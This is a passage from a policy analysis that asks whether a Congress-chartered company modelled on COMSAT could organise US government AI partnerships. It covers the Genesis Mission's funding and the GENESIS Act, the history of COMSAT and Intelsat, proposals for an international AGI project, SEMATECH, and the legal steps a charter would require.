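These cases could make a company chartered by Congress, like COMSAT, more attractive to both sides. In his memo, Michael complained of having to rely on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". A charter could guarantee the government access to certain models and settle in advance who decides which uses are acceptable. It could also protect the companies by requiring officials to give notice and a hearing before cutting one off, and by forbidding them to punish public criticism. The NSA's requests would be easier to defend if they were based on a law that Congress had debated, with published criteria and a right of appeal.

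The same events also give each side reasons to avoid a chartered company. Officials delayed a major model and apparently received early warning of a security problem without asking Congress to create one. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because it owned its models and had other customers. If it had put its best models into a chartered company, a board that included presidential appointees might have accepted "all lawful uses" over its objections. The founders of such a company would also have to agree on autonomous weapons at the start, which Anthropic and the Pentagon failed to do in three months of negotiation.

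The second reading seems stronger for now. The government can already get much of what it wants through informal pressure, and the companies have just seen how quickly a friendly partnership can turn into a blacklisting. This could change if Anthropic wins before the full D.C. Circuit, because the government would lose one of its tools. Officials might then ask Congress for clearer powers, but a law on military access to AI models would provide those more directly than a new company would.

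## Who pays for the Genesis Mission, and whether Congress will write it into law

A body like COMSAT would need its own act of Congress and funding that lasts beyond a single budget, and the Genesis Mission so far has neither. Most of its federal money comes from existing research budgets, and companies contribute mainly computing and access to AI models. The only bill that would write the whole mission into law would keep it as an Energy Department program.

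### Where the money comes from

The announced figures run to billions of dollars, but they count different things and partly overlap:

| Amount | Announced | Kind of money | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 million | July 2025 | New appropriation | AI models for science, built by laboratories and companies |
| $115 million | July 2025 | New appropriation | AI at NNSA |
| $320 million | December 2025 | Mostly existing budgets, plus some of the new money above | The mission's shared platform, models, robotics and data |
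| $294 million | March 2026 | Mostly existing budgets | Research awards |
| More than $5 billion | July 2026 | Apparently existing budgets of about 15 agencies | Awards, datasets and research facilities |
| More than $800 million | July 2026 | Partner commitments, mainly in kind | Computing, model access, expertise and some cash |
| $2.5 billion | November 2026 | Partner commitments, updated total | Computing, model access, AI tokens and other support |

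Only the first two rows, which total $265 million, are clearly money that Congress added for this work. Both come from the budget law that President Trump signed in July 2025. Hill Heat's *Review of the Department of Energy Re-Organization* (2025) traces the $150 million to a section on "transformational" AI models. The Department of Energy had only until September 2026 to commit that money, according to Granted AI, a company that sells grant-writing software. NNSA has until 2029 to use its $115 million, which the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026) lists among the law's weapons spending.

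The $320 million overlaps with those sums. The department's announcement, reprinted in insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025), lists the 2025 law and "other DOE appropriations" as the sources of the money. According to *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, most of the money for the December awards and the March call for proposals came from the department's regular annual budget, and some of it supports work that the Office of Science was already funding.

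Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July that the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA and other agencies would provide the $5 billion (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The money covers future funding calls, datasets and facilities, so the 278 projects that the Energy Department announced the same day can account for only a small part of it. There appears to be no public breakdown by agency or year, and the total may also include the Energy Department's own awards.

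Company pledges grew from more than $800 million in July, by the Department of Energy's count, to $2.5 billion by late November, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). The $2.4 billion reported in October must include most of the July pledges, because the two together would exceed the November total. The pledges are worth less than the same amount in cash. A company that values its computing credits at list price probably spends much less to provide them, and scientists may not use them all.

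Public and private commitments to the Genesis Mission total roughly $8 billion, excluding obvious double counting, over an unstated number of years. That is close to the $7 billion that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent on computing in 2024 alone. Private projects announced in 2026 are much larger. Brookfield's campus at Paducah should cost more than $100 billion by 2031. If the spending is even, that is about $20 billion a year, and the Genesis Mission commitments would cover about five months of it.

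IFP concludes that the department cannot match industry's spending on computers, so it should consider coordinating others' work and reducing their risks. Gil wants more money, and told Wilkinson that the mission is "limited by funding" and that partnerships help because everyone can contribute something.

### The first 297 projects

The March call offered $293.76 million from six Department of Energy offices. It had two sizes of award, according to *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026). Phase I teams could get $500,000 to $750,000, enough for a small group to test an idea. Phase II teams could get $6 million to $15 million over three years.

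The Department of Energy selected 278 projects in July. It says it chose them by merit review and that the call drew more applications than any before it. Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. AI companies therefore take part mostly by supplying models.

Companies take part far more often than they lead. The July projects involve 157 companies and 142 universities, but the department did not say how many projects include at least one company. Every Phase II team must include a laboratory, a company and a university or other nonprofit, according to IFP, so the 13 Phase II projects and the 19 that companies lead add up to at least 32. The true number is probably much higher.

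The largest award is $60 million over three years for using AI to build nuclear facilities faster and run them more cheaply. It apparently went to Prometheus, a project led by Idaho National Laboratory. Penn State, a partner in the project, calls it the first Phase II award. The amount is four times the Phase II maximum that Liu reported, and the department has not publicly explained the difference.

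In October the Department of Energy gave 12 more Phase II teams a total of $159 million, about $13 million each. Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a detailed computer model of its demonstration device. The University of California San Diego plans to expand a database of RNA structures fivefold for training AI models. Fermilab will use AI to design chips that survive radiation and extreme cold. The department also added six Phase I projects and reported a total of 297, one more than the two announcements add up to.

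The awards seem to cost more than the call offered. If every July project except the 13 largest is in Phase I, the 283 smaller awards come to between $142 million and $212 million. The 13 largest add $219 million, for a total of at least $361 million. The most likely explanation is that the department will pay for the later years of the three-year projects out of future budgets. In that case, some of the mission's first awards depend on money that Congress has not approved.

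In December 2026 it was too early to expect many results from these projects, since the first were due to start work in October. In the October announcement, Gil said the Phase II teams had "already demonstrated what is possible", but the project descriptions cover what the teams will build, not what they have found. Wilkinson's review of the first year lists the platform's launch and the choice of teams as the main signs of progress. Outsiders will at least be able to check whether the teams meet some of their goals, such as the size of the RNA database.

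IFP wants many more goals of that kind. It praises the nuclear energy challenge, which aims to halve reactor delivery times and cut operating costs by more than 50 percent. But it thinks the department has too many priorities, and notes that the Manhattan Project had one goal. Having fewer priorities is good advice for getting results, but it could lose the program votes in Congress. The July projects reach all 50 states, and IFP accepts that members may resist a narrower program that leaves out their own laboratories.

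Later rounds could also change under a proposed White House budget office rule, which Kovac says would let political appointees, instead of peer reviewers, decide which research proposals get federal money. Thousands of scientists have objected. Kratsios defends the change by saying that fewer applicants now propose groundbreaking ideas.

### Whether the mission takes money from other research

Cho reported that some scientists feared for their budgets when the department created separate offices for AI and fusion in late 2025. They worried that the Office of Science, which funds research from biofuels to particle physics, would shrink.

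The most specific allegations come from two posts on Granted AI's blog. Almeida (2026) writes that nuclear physicists at the national laboratories learned in March that their program budgets would fall by about a third because the department was moving the money to the Genesis Mission. Griffin (2026), in *DOE's AI Genesis Mission Shifts Funds From Traditional Grants*, puts the amount moved at nearly 10 percent of the Office of Science's $8.4 billion budget.

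The second claim looks too high. Ten percent would be about $840 million, but the December awards and the March call total $614 million, and some of that comes from the 2025 law and other offices.

The nuclear physics claim is more plausible but hard to confirm. Congress raised the nuclear physics budget from $826 million to $866 million for 2026, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). If research groups still lost a third of their money, the department must have put it to other uses. But the same budget also pays for large machines, including a collider at Brookhaven that stopped running in 2026, so the Genesis Mission may not have received all of it.

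Gil disputed the reports of diverted research funds in his November interview with Zhang. Even if all $265 million of new money went into the two rounds of funding, about $350 million had to come from regular budgets. If most of that was already going to AI projects, the department has largely relabeled existing work and other fields have lost little. The critics are right if the money used to pay for experiments and graduate students. The public figures can't show which happened without a list of what each program spent before and after the mission began.

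Critics also argue more broadly that the administration is cutting the research on which the mission depends. Its 2027 budget request would cut NSF's budget from about $8.8 billion to $4 billion, a reduction almost as large as the $5 billion pledged for AI in science. Asad Ramzanali, who was chief of staff of the White House science office under President Biden, told Liu that the Genesis awards are welcome but cannot replace NSF, which has supported AI research for decades. NSF replied that its work and the Energy Department's complement each other. Representative Deborah Ross, a Democrat from North Carolina, similarly criticized cuts at the Energy Department itself, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

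The cuts could hurt the mission's environmental research, for example. One of the mission's 26 challenges is to predict water supplies with AI models trained on observations of the air and land. Yet *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the request would close a major atmospheric measurement facility and end most of the department's management of environmental data. Models could still learn from old records, but they would miss new conditions, and researchers would have less new data to test them against.

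Congress may prevent much of this. The House committee's bill would give the department's biological and environmental research $800 million, about twice the request. But the money helps only if the agencies spend it. When lawmakers asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants, he said he did not know the details, according to Kovac.

### The 2027 budget

The administration's main request for the mission was $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum. The money would have helped run the Lux, Equinox and Solstice supercomputers, upgraded the laboratories that house them and supported quantum computing. Taxpayers would therefore have paid part of the cost of Solstice, whose terms remain largely unpublished. Zhang reports that the department planned to take the money from funds that Congress had set aside for hydrogen projects under Biden.

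Appropriators in both chambers rejected the request. The House committee's report does not mention the office, according to the Congressional Research Service. The committee also refused to fund a new Office of Fusion, saying that an existing office should bring fusion to market.

The House may still support the mission. Its Appropriations Committee says its $8.525 billion for the Office of Science includes more support for AI and the Genesis Mission, and its bill would raise the office's computing budget by $59 million. The committee also left out the administration's other large transfer from the same infrastructure law, so it may have objected mainly to the source of the money. According to AGU (2026), an association of earth and space scientists, the committee wanted more information about the mission's costs and infrastructure needs.

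In November the Senate committee released a draft that would cap spending on Genesis work across three of the department's offices at about $468 million, Wilkinson reports. The department's $1.2 billion request also covered quantum computing, so the gap between the two figures is smaller than it looks. The cap is about three-quarters of what the department offered in its first two rounds. It could also reassure the physicists by limiting how much money the department could move into the mission from elsewhere.

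The House and Senate had not agreed on a final bill by early December. A temporary law keeps the department at 2026 funding levels until December 11, 2026. The original deadline for Phase I teams to apply for the larger awards comes six days later, so the teams may have to write three-year plans without knowing the department's budget for the current year.

Annual budgets make it hard to plan a ten-year program. Gil calls the mission "a decade-long endeavor" and says it cannot reach the intended scale without Congress "making it their own". A chartered company could get steadier funding from private shareholders, but Congress would first have to create it.

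### The GENESIS Act

H.R. 6360, the GENESIS Act, is the only bill that appears to cover the whole mission. Representative Mike Kennedy, a Utah Republican, introduced it on December 2, 2025, eight days after Trump signed the executive order. His office describes the bill in *Rep. Kennedy Introduces GENESIS Act to Accelerate Scientific Discovery Through Artificial Intelligence* as a way to help the national laboratories combine AI, data and researchers in one system.

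The bill has two sections, one giving its name and the other giving the executive order the force of law, according to BillTrack50's *US HR6360* (2025). It went to the House Science Committee on the day Kennedy introduced it, and there is no sign of a vote or a Senate version since. AIP's *Growth, Energy, and National Excellence through Science, Innovation, and Security (GENESIS) Act* (2025) lists two Republican cosponsors and no Democrats. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

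If Congress wrote the mission into law, a future president could no longer end it by revoking the executive order. That matters because the program should outlast Trump's term by several years. Biden's administration proposed a similar AI program for the Energy Department, called FASST, but IFP notes that it never got beyond planning.

Otherwise the bill would change little. It provides no money and gives companies no enforceable rights. Kennedy wrote it two months before the Genesis Mission Consortium existed. The order does not require a consortium, so a later energy secretary could presumably close the current one and still obey the law.

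Other senators have proposed narrower programs with support from both parties. The Homestake AI Act, from Republican Mike Rounds and Democrat Martin Heinrich, would start a pilot program in the Department of Energy to collect and sequence genetic samples from unusual places, according to Ripon Advance's *Rounds sponsors bipartisan Homestake AI Act to speed cures for myriad diseases* (2026). Another bill, S. 4770, would have the department set up a central source of data for biological research that uses AI.

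None of these three bills would create a separate legal entity, issue shares or give a board control over companies' chips or models. The proposals for public stakes in AI companies would not do any of this for the Genesis partners either. Supporters of a charter would have to write a new bill and persuade Congress to pass it. Congressional appropriators have just declined to fund a new office for the mission inside an existing department.

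## How COMSAT worked, and what an AI version would need

COMSAT did well at the job Congress gave it, but it started under conditions that AI companies do not face. In 1962 nobody was selling satellite communications, and only the government had the rockets to launch satellites. The Genesis Mission's partners already sell AI and own most of the computers that run it. COMSAT is therefore a poor precedent for them, though parts of its model could still be useful.

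### Why Congress created COMSAT

In April 1961, the Soviet Union put the first person in space. Two days later, President Kennedy asked his aides how the US could win the space race. Vice President Lyndon Johnson recommended landing on the moon and building a global satellite communications system, and Kennedy announced both plans in May. The US was behind in human spaceflight but ahead in communications satellites, so a global system offered a quick victory. It would also carry American culture to developing countries whose support both superpowers wanted. Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar tell this history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

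AT&T might have built a satellite system first. It ran most of the country's telephone service and nearly all of its international calls, and in 1960 it asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch an experimental satellite. The government had no policy for such a request, according to Whalen's *Communications Satellites*, a history published by NASA. President Eisenhower had planned to leave much of the research to a private company that would invest $10 million. Edward Welsh, a space adviser to Kennedy, told the COMSAT History Project that the company was in effect AT&T.

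Kennedy's officials did not want AT&T to have a monopoly, and they also disliked its technology. AT&T was working on satellites in medium orbits. These satellites move across the sky, so a network needs many of them and expensive ground stations to track them. Such a network could work well between the US and Europe, where most of the calls were, but was a poor way to reach developing countries. The military preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and need simpler ground stations.

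Federal departments disagreed about who should own the satellite system. The Defense Department wanted a private owner because it feared that passing a law would take too long. The State Department preferred public ownership, partly so that it could negotiate with foreign governments itself. The Justice Department also leaned toward public ownership because it worried about monopoly. The FCC backed a plan for the telephone and telegraph carriers to own the system, while Senator Estes Kefauver wanted public ownership. This account comes from Nicholas Katzenbach, who was at the Justice Department (Seavey 1985, *Interview with Nicholas Katzenbach*).

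In his *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker* (1962), Kennedy proposed a compromise in which a private company, chartered by Congress, would run the system and sell shares to the public. He called the system "a government-created monopoly" and thought it would be wrong to let only a few existing companies own something the government had helped develop.

Ten Democratic senators filibustered the bill because they did not trust a semi-private company with public policy. The Senate voted to end the debate on August 14, 1962, its first successful vote to do so since 1927, according to *Turning Point*, a Senate history. The Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Communications Satellite Corporation* lists a telecommunications union and an assistant attorney general in the Kennedy administration among the opponents' allies. The bill became law on August 31.

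A chartered AI company would probably face similar opposition from people who think the government is giving away too much and from people who think it is taking too much control.

### What Congress set up

The *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* authorized COMSAT, a for-profit company that "will not be an agency or establishment of the United States Government". COMSAT could build, own and run a satellite system, alone or with foreign partners, and sell communication channels to carriers and other approved customers. Congress kept the right to change or repeal the law at any time.

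The carriers could own up to half of the voting shares, and the public could buy the rest. No other shareholder could own more than 10 percent. The government did not take shares.

The board had 15 directors. Six represented the carriers, six represented the other shareholders, and the president appointed three with the Senate's consent. No single carrier could vote for more than three directors, so AT&T could not fill all of the carriers' seats. The three presidential appointees could decide a vote if the other 12 directors split evenly.

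The government had much more influence through regulation than through the board. The FCC had to approve the satellites' technical design and any major addition to the system. After the first share sale, COMSAT needed the FCC's permission to issue more shares or borrow money. The FCC also had to ensure that every approved carrier could use the system on fair terms, so it could have intervened if COMSAT had offered AT&T a better deal than a small rival.

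The president had to review COMSAT's work, supervise its dealings with foreign governments and make sure federal agencies could use the satellites. If the secretary of state thought service to a particular country was in the national interest, the FCC had to start proceedings to require it. But the president had no general power to give the company orders. If COMSAT strayed from the purposes of the act, the attorney general had to ask a court to stop it.

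COMSAT's managers therefore knew what each official could demand and through which procedure. Anthropic and the Pentagon had no such agreed process in 2026. The act still left room for political pressure, because COMSAT needed permission to borrow money and so had good reason to keep its regulator happy.

### COMSAT's early success

COMSAT raised $200 million in 1964, or about $2 billion in today's money. Time's *Wall Street* reports that it sold shares at $20 each, and that brokers limited customers to 50 shares or fewer because demand was so strong. Time counted 190,000 shareholders, and the company warned them not to assume anything about when it would make a profit. Investors were willing to fund a long-term project with no earnings, and access to such funding is the main financial attraction of a charter over annual appropriations.

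The money was supposed to pay for dozens of medium-orbit satellites. COMSAT turned down a joint offer from AT&T and RCA and instead bought a geostationary satellite from Hughes Aircraft. AT&T was one of COMSAT's owners, so the decision suggests that the limits on carriers' power worked.

COMSAT launched its first satellite, Early Bird, in April 1965. Whalen writes that it had almost ten times the capacity of the undersea telephone cables at nearly a tenth of the price. NASA used many of the early circuits for its own communications, so the government was an important customer as well as a regulator. Coverage became global in July 1969, days before half a billion people watched the moon landing.

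By then COMSAT was running the satellites for Intelsat, the international organization that owned them. The US, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries had founded it in August 1964 under temporary agreements. Countries invested in the system, paid to use it and received a share of the returns.

Votes depended on expected use. The US began with 60.1 percent, and its share could not fall below 50.5 percent under the temporary agreements. Important decisions needed the US votes plus another 12.5 percent, so the US needed some European support. For certain decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5 percent, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them.

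COMSAT cast the American votes and managed the system, hiring other companies to build the satellites. This made it powerful, but its power depended on agreements the US had promised to renegotiate.

### Why COMSAT lost its position

The permanent agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the US vote at 40 percent and transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat's own staff by 1979. American officials had expected to lose influence and had accepted this in return for a fast start and control over the early decisions, including the choice of satellite.

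COMSAT still had the valuable privilege of being the only American company that could buy capacity directly from Intelsat and resell it in the US. *Telecommunications* (1996), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, states that the State Department, the Commerce Department and the FCC together decided how COMSAT should vote at Intelsat meetings. Although COMSAT was a private company, it acted for the government in these votes.

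In 1984 President Reagan allowed American rivals to run international satellite systems. At first the FCC barred them from carrying calls that connected to the public telephone network, to avoid harming Intelsat financially. The government had created a favored system and then spent years protecting it. This supports Adam Thierer's concern about officials picking winners, even though COMSAT's early record is a fairly good argument for government involvement.

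Fiber-optic cables then took much of the telephone traffic because they avoid the echo and half-second delay of a geostationary satellite. The number of countries with such cables rose from 37 in 1988 to nearly 100 in 1996. PanAmSat, a private American company, began launching satellites in 1988 and built a global system, according to GAO's *Telecommunications* (2004).

PanAmSat sued COMSAT in 1989, alleging that it was abusing its monopoly. Wong (1998) explains in the law review article *2001* that the courts treated COMSAT as immune for what it did as the official US member of Intelsat. An appeals court upheld the dismissal of the lawsuit in 1997 because PanAmSat's remaining evidence was too weak. COMSAT's treaty role thus gave it protection from antitrust law, even though Congress had required it in 1962 to comply with that law.

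By 1998 many in Congress wanted to end the arrangement. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress Seeks to Privatize Global Satellite Operators* quotes PanAmSat's lawyer calling COMSAT "nothing more than a middleman marking up the price". A group of telephone companies estimated that full privatization would save American consumers $2.9 billion over ten years. The companies stood to gain from lower prices, so the estimate deserves some caution, but the FCC also found that customers could save 17 to 35 percent if Intelsat and its maritime counterpart, Inmarsat, had to compete.

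COMSAT had complaints too. It told GAO that many Intelsat members thought their duty to serve every country at equal prices made it hard to compete. The FCC also controlled COMSAT's borrowing. Wong reports that COMSAT earned less than $9 million on revenue of more than $500 million in 1996. That is less than one would expect from a company making easy money from a monopoly, but the figures include COMSAT's other businesses, so they don't show how profitable its Intelsat resales were.

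The FCC decided in 1999 to let American customers buy directly from Intelsat, as Energy Daily reported. In March 2000 Congress ended COMSAT's special legal protections, the board seats filled by the president and the limits on who could own its shares. The defense company Lockheed Martin had been waiting for that change and completed its $2 billion purchase of COMSAT that August, according to The Washington Times (2000). Intelsat became a private company in 2001. It later sought to buy the Lockheed unit that had taken over COMSAT's main satellite business, according to the FCC's page *Lockheed Martin/COMSAT and Intelsat*.

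COMSAT helped create a global satellite system within seven years, but Congress took 38 years to remove its privileges. If Congress chartered an AI company, it would be wise to set an end date for any monopoly at the start.

### Intelsat as a model for AGI

MacAskill and Hadshar think Intelsat is a promising model for building AGI internationally. People usually compare such a project to the Manhattan Project or to CERN, the European physics laboratory. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that AGI will mainly have commercial uses, so a commercial organization is a better guide than a weapons program or a scientific one.

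They draw two main lessons from Intelsat. The first is that several countries can build a technology of great commercial and strategic value together and achieve their goals. The second is that a leading country can gain from sharing. The US could have built a satellite system alone, but it wanted other countries to welcome the system and needed ground stations on their territory.

MacAskill and Hadshar also like some features of Intelsat's design. Weighted votes gave the US control of most decisions and its allies some influence over the major ones. Starting with a few countries and temporary agreements let the founders set it up in two years. Finally, through the project, the government got geostationary satellites instead of AT&T's medium-orbit network. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that an AGI project could similarly favor safe and beneficial uses of AI.

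Forethought is candid about four ways in which AGI differs from satellites:

- AGI could be worth far more. MacAskill and Hadshar think this makes agreement easier, because even a small share would be very valuable, but it also makes fair sharing more important.
- It will probably matter much more to the military. Governments may refuse to share it, so they suggest limiting full access to a few close allies.
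- Governments have been less involved in AI. NASA and the Defense Department developed much of the early satellite technology, whereas private companies lead in AI and own almost all of the specialized chips.
- The US depends more on its allies. It needs chips from Taiwan and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands, which gives other countries more bargaining power and could slow the negotiations.

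MacAskill and Hadshar conclude that these differences do not undermine the model. That seems too optimistic about the role of governments. In 1964, the countries negotiating over Intelsat controlled most of what the project needed. A treaty on AGI would commit governments to share something that companies own, so each government would first have to buy, license or seize it. They acknowledge that this makes a project harder to establish, but they mostly discuss whether governments could hire enough experts and say little about why the companies would agree.

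MacAskill offers a partial answer in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which he presents as tentative work in progress. His project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than those the companies would otherwise do. The US would hold 52 percent of the shares, other founding countries 15 percent, and countries that obeyed the rules 10 percent. Later members and investors could buy the remaining 23 percent, but companies would get no votes.

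Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the US could make them alone. Releasing a model or choosing its basic values would require two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founding countries. Data centers would have kill switches that every founding country's leaders could use, in case the US tried to take over the project.

MacAskill thinks the main advantage of a single project over regulated private development is that it would not have to race against rivals and could slow down at dangerous moments. He also expects better security. The drawbacks he lists are less innovation and the danger that whoever controls the project could abuse it. These drawbacks are large, and he is not confident that the benefits outweigh them.

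The proposed compute threshold already looks out of date. Member countries would need approval for training runs outside the project that exceed 10^27 operations. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than a tenth of that. The rule would not have covered those models, although MacAskill allows the project to change the threshold.

His plan also has no equivalent of COMSAT. The project would hire existing AI companies directly, and governments would hold the votes. Even if the US eventually joined an Intelsat for AGI, Congress might not have to charter a new American company.

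### COMSAT and the Genesis partnerships compared

| Feature | COMSAT in the 1960s | Genesis partnerships, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Its own act of Congress | An executive order and general laws; no act for the whole mission |
| Separate entity | A for-profit corporation | None; a nonprofit administers the consortium under contract |
| Own capital | $200 million from selling shares | None apparent; research budgets and company pledges |
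| Board | 15 directors who ran the company | No published governing board |
| Government seats | Three of 15 | None, but the Energy Department makes the main decisions |
| Exclusive mandate | Only US participant in Intelsat | None; rivals work with the same laboratories |
| Open access | Fair terms for all approved carriers, enforced by the FCC | Award winners apply to the department for access |
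| Regulator | FCC | None specific to the mission; the department sets conditions by contract |

The partnerships lack nearly every feature that made COMSAT a chartered company. The Energy Department could close some of the easier gaps without a new law, by publishing rules for access or setting up an advisory board. These changes would make the consortium better organized and more transparent, but it would still have no assets to manage and no power over its members.

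The government also has more direct control over the Genesis Mission than it had over COMSAT. Energy Secretary Chris Wright can decide which research to fund, while presidential appointees held only a fifth of the seats on COMSAT's board. Turning the mission into a company like COMSAT could bring in private money and help it last longer, but the government could have to give up some of that control.

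### What the government controlled in 1962

AT&T could build a satellite but needed the government to launch it. NASA launched Telstar, AT&T's first active satellite, at the company's expense in July 1962, seven weeks before the COMSAT bill became law. Several companies already had valuable satellite technology, but none had a working commercial network or paying satellite customers to lose, so Congress could assign the business to a new company.

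The government has nothing comparable to offer AI companies, which already build and sell frontier models without its computers, data or land. Its nearest equivalent to the launch pad may be its power to delay or restrict new models, which it used several times in 2026. A company that could not sell its best models without federal approval might join a chartered body to get reliable permission, much as AT&T needed NASA's rockets. This would be a much more coercive bargain, though, because officials would be withholding permission to use models the company already has, rather than supplying something it lacked, as NASA did for AT&T.

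Money is another obstacle. COMSAT started with about $2 billion in today's dollars. Anthropic was valued at $1.3 trillion when it went public, 650 times as much. A new company could not plausibly raise enough from an ordinary share sale to buy the leading labs. Congress could instead offer the labs' owners shares in the new company, but the owners would have to believe those shares were worth more than the businesses they gave up.

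COMSAT sold satellite capacity wholesale to the carriers, and AT&T kept its telephone network and customers. The closest AI equivalent would be a company that owned shared infrastructure, such as very secure data centers, and sold access to AI companies, which would keep their models. This would be far easier to negotiate than a merger of AI research, but it would not end the race between those companies, and ending it is much of what supporters of a joint project want.

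The argument about monopoly is also different for AI. In 1961 AT&T was far ahead, and officials wanted COMSAT partly to prevent it from controlling a new industry. AI has several strong competitors, and combining them would create the kind of monopoly that Kennedy's officials feared. The COMSAT precedent would fit better if one company used AI to automate its research and left everyone else far behind, because its position would then be more like AT&T's in 1960.

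### SEMATECH, a looser alternative

American companies can pool work with federal help without forming anything like COMSAT. Fourteen American chipmakers founded SEMATECH, a research consortium based in Austin, Texas, in 1987 out of worry about Japanese competition. They included Intel, AMD and IBM, which are all now Genesis partners. Congress authorized the Defense Department to support SEMATECH, and the department paid about $100 million a year, roughly half the budget. The companies paid the rest and lent engineers.

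SEMATECH made no chips for sale, and its members remained competitors. They were reluctant to share their best production methods, so the consortium increasingly worked with the suppliers of chipmaking equipment. Every member needed better equipment and could help improve it without giving away much. Three companies left in the early 1990s, but the others continued, and federal funding ended in 1996.

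American chipmakers recovered in the early 1990s, but it is hard to tell how much SEMATECH contributed, because Japanese firms were having problems and American companies were moving into more profitable kinds of chips. Still, SEMATECH shows that fierce competitors will sometimes pay for shared work if it does not threaten their main products.

AI companies have some problems of this kind, since they all need to protect model weights from foreign spies and could use better tests for dangerous capabilities. A joint laboratory could develop secure hardware or testing methods, and each company would pay dues and keep its own models. The Genesis Mission Consortium is already closer to SEMATECH than to COMSAT, but SEMATECH had a shared budget, a building and its own research program. If the partners want to do more together, adding those features would be a much smaller step than seeking a charter.

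A consortium like SEMATECH suits problems on which companies' interests already overlap. SEMATECH could not tell Intel what to build or when to sell it, and an AI version could not make OpenAI delay a risky model. Such a consortium would not satisfy Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wants the leading labs to merge.

### What a charter for AI would require

Congress would have to settle at least these matters to create a chartered AI company:

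1. Choose its job. A company that runs secure data centers needs very different powers from one that develops AGI, and a vague mission would invite years of disputes.
2. Pass an act that authorizes the company. The Energy Department could not simply turn its consortium into a government corporation, because agencies need specific authority from Congress to set one up. The partners could form an ordinary joint company themselves, but it would have no special mandate.
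3. Decide who owns it and what they contribute. Cash is easy to count, but a model that becomes outdated within months is hard to value. Congress might also limit each shareholder's votes, as it did with AT&T.
4. Get the companies to agree, or pay them. If the government took models or chips by force, the Constitution would require just compensation, and the owners would probably sue over the amount.
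5. Give the board clear powers. The law should make clear whether directors can order a training run, stop a release or approve a military use, and whether the government's directors have a veto.
6. Set the terms for federal help. COMSAT paid NASA for launches. An AI company might pay for land and laboratory staff, and it would need rules on classified data.
7. Name a regulator and guarantee fair access. Otherwise the owners could keep the best models or computers for themselves and shut out smaller competitors.
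8. Provide antitrust cover, with limits on what the companies may agree to.
9. Set a date for Congress to review or end the company's privileges.

The companies would need protection from antitrust suits. Suppose three of them agreed to hold back their new models for three months while a joint team tested them. This might be very good for safety, but it would also be an agreement among competitors to keep products off the market. A customer or a smaller rival could sue, and the companies might face years of litigation even if they won.

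The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some antitrust protection to joint research ventures that register with the government. Courts weigh a registered venture's benefits against its harm to competition, and successful plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses instead of the usual triple damages. This would probably be enough for a SEMATECH-type project on security. Relying on it for a merger of the leading labs, or for an agreement about when to sell their models, would be much riskier.

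The Defense Production Act goes further by letting the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defense and giving participants a defense against antitrust claims if they follow the approved plan. Such an agreement could cover an emergency effort to protect model weights, but it would not create a company, raise capital or settle who owns the results.

A charter could include a broader exemption, but Congress should keep it narrow. Congress could protect joint safety tests, for instance, and still forbid the companies to fix prices or divide up customers. COMSAT's treaty immunity made it harder for competitors to challenge its conduct, and an AI company with similar protection could do more damage because so many industries would depend on its product.

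Time may be the hardest constraint. It took 15 months to get from Kennedy's announcement to the COMSAT law, and almost four years to get to the first satellite. At the same pace, a campaign that began in December 2026 would produce a law in March 2028 and a working system in November 2030. Aschenbrenner now expects superintelligence in 2028. Congress could move faster in a crisis, and an AI company could start with existing data centers instead of waiting for a new technology. But if his forecast is roughly right, supporters of a charter would need to write much of the bill before the crisis came.
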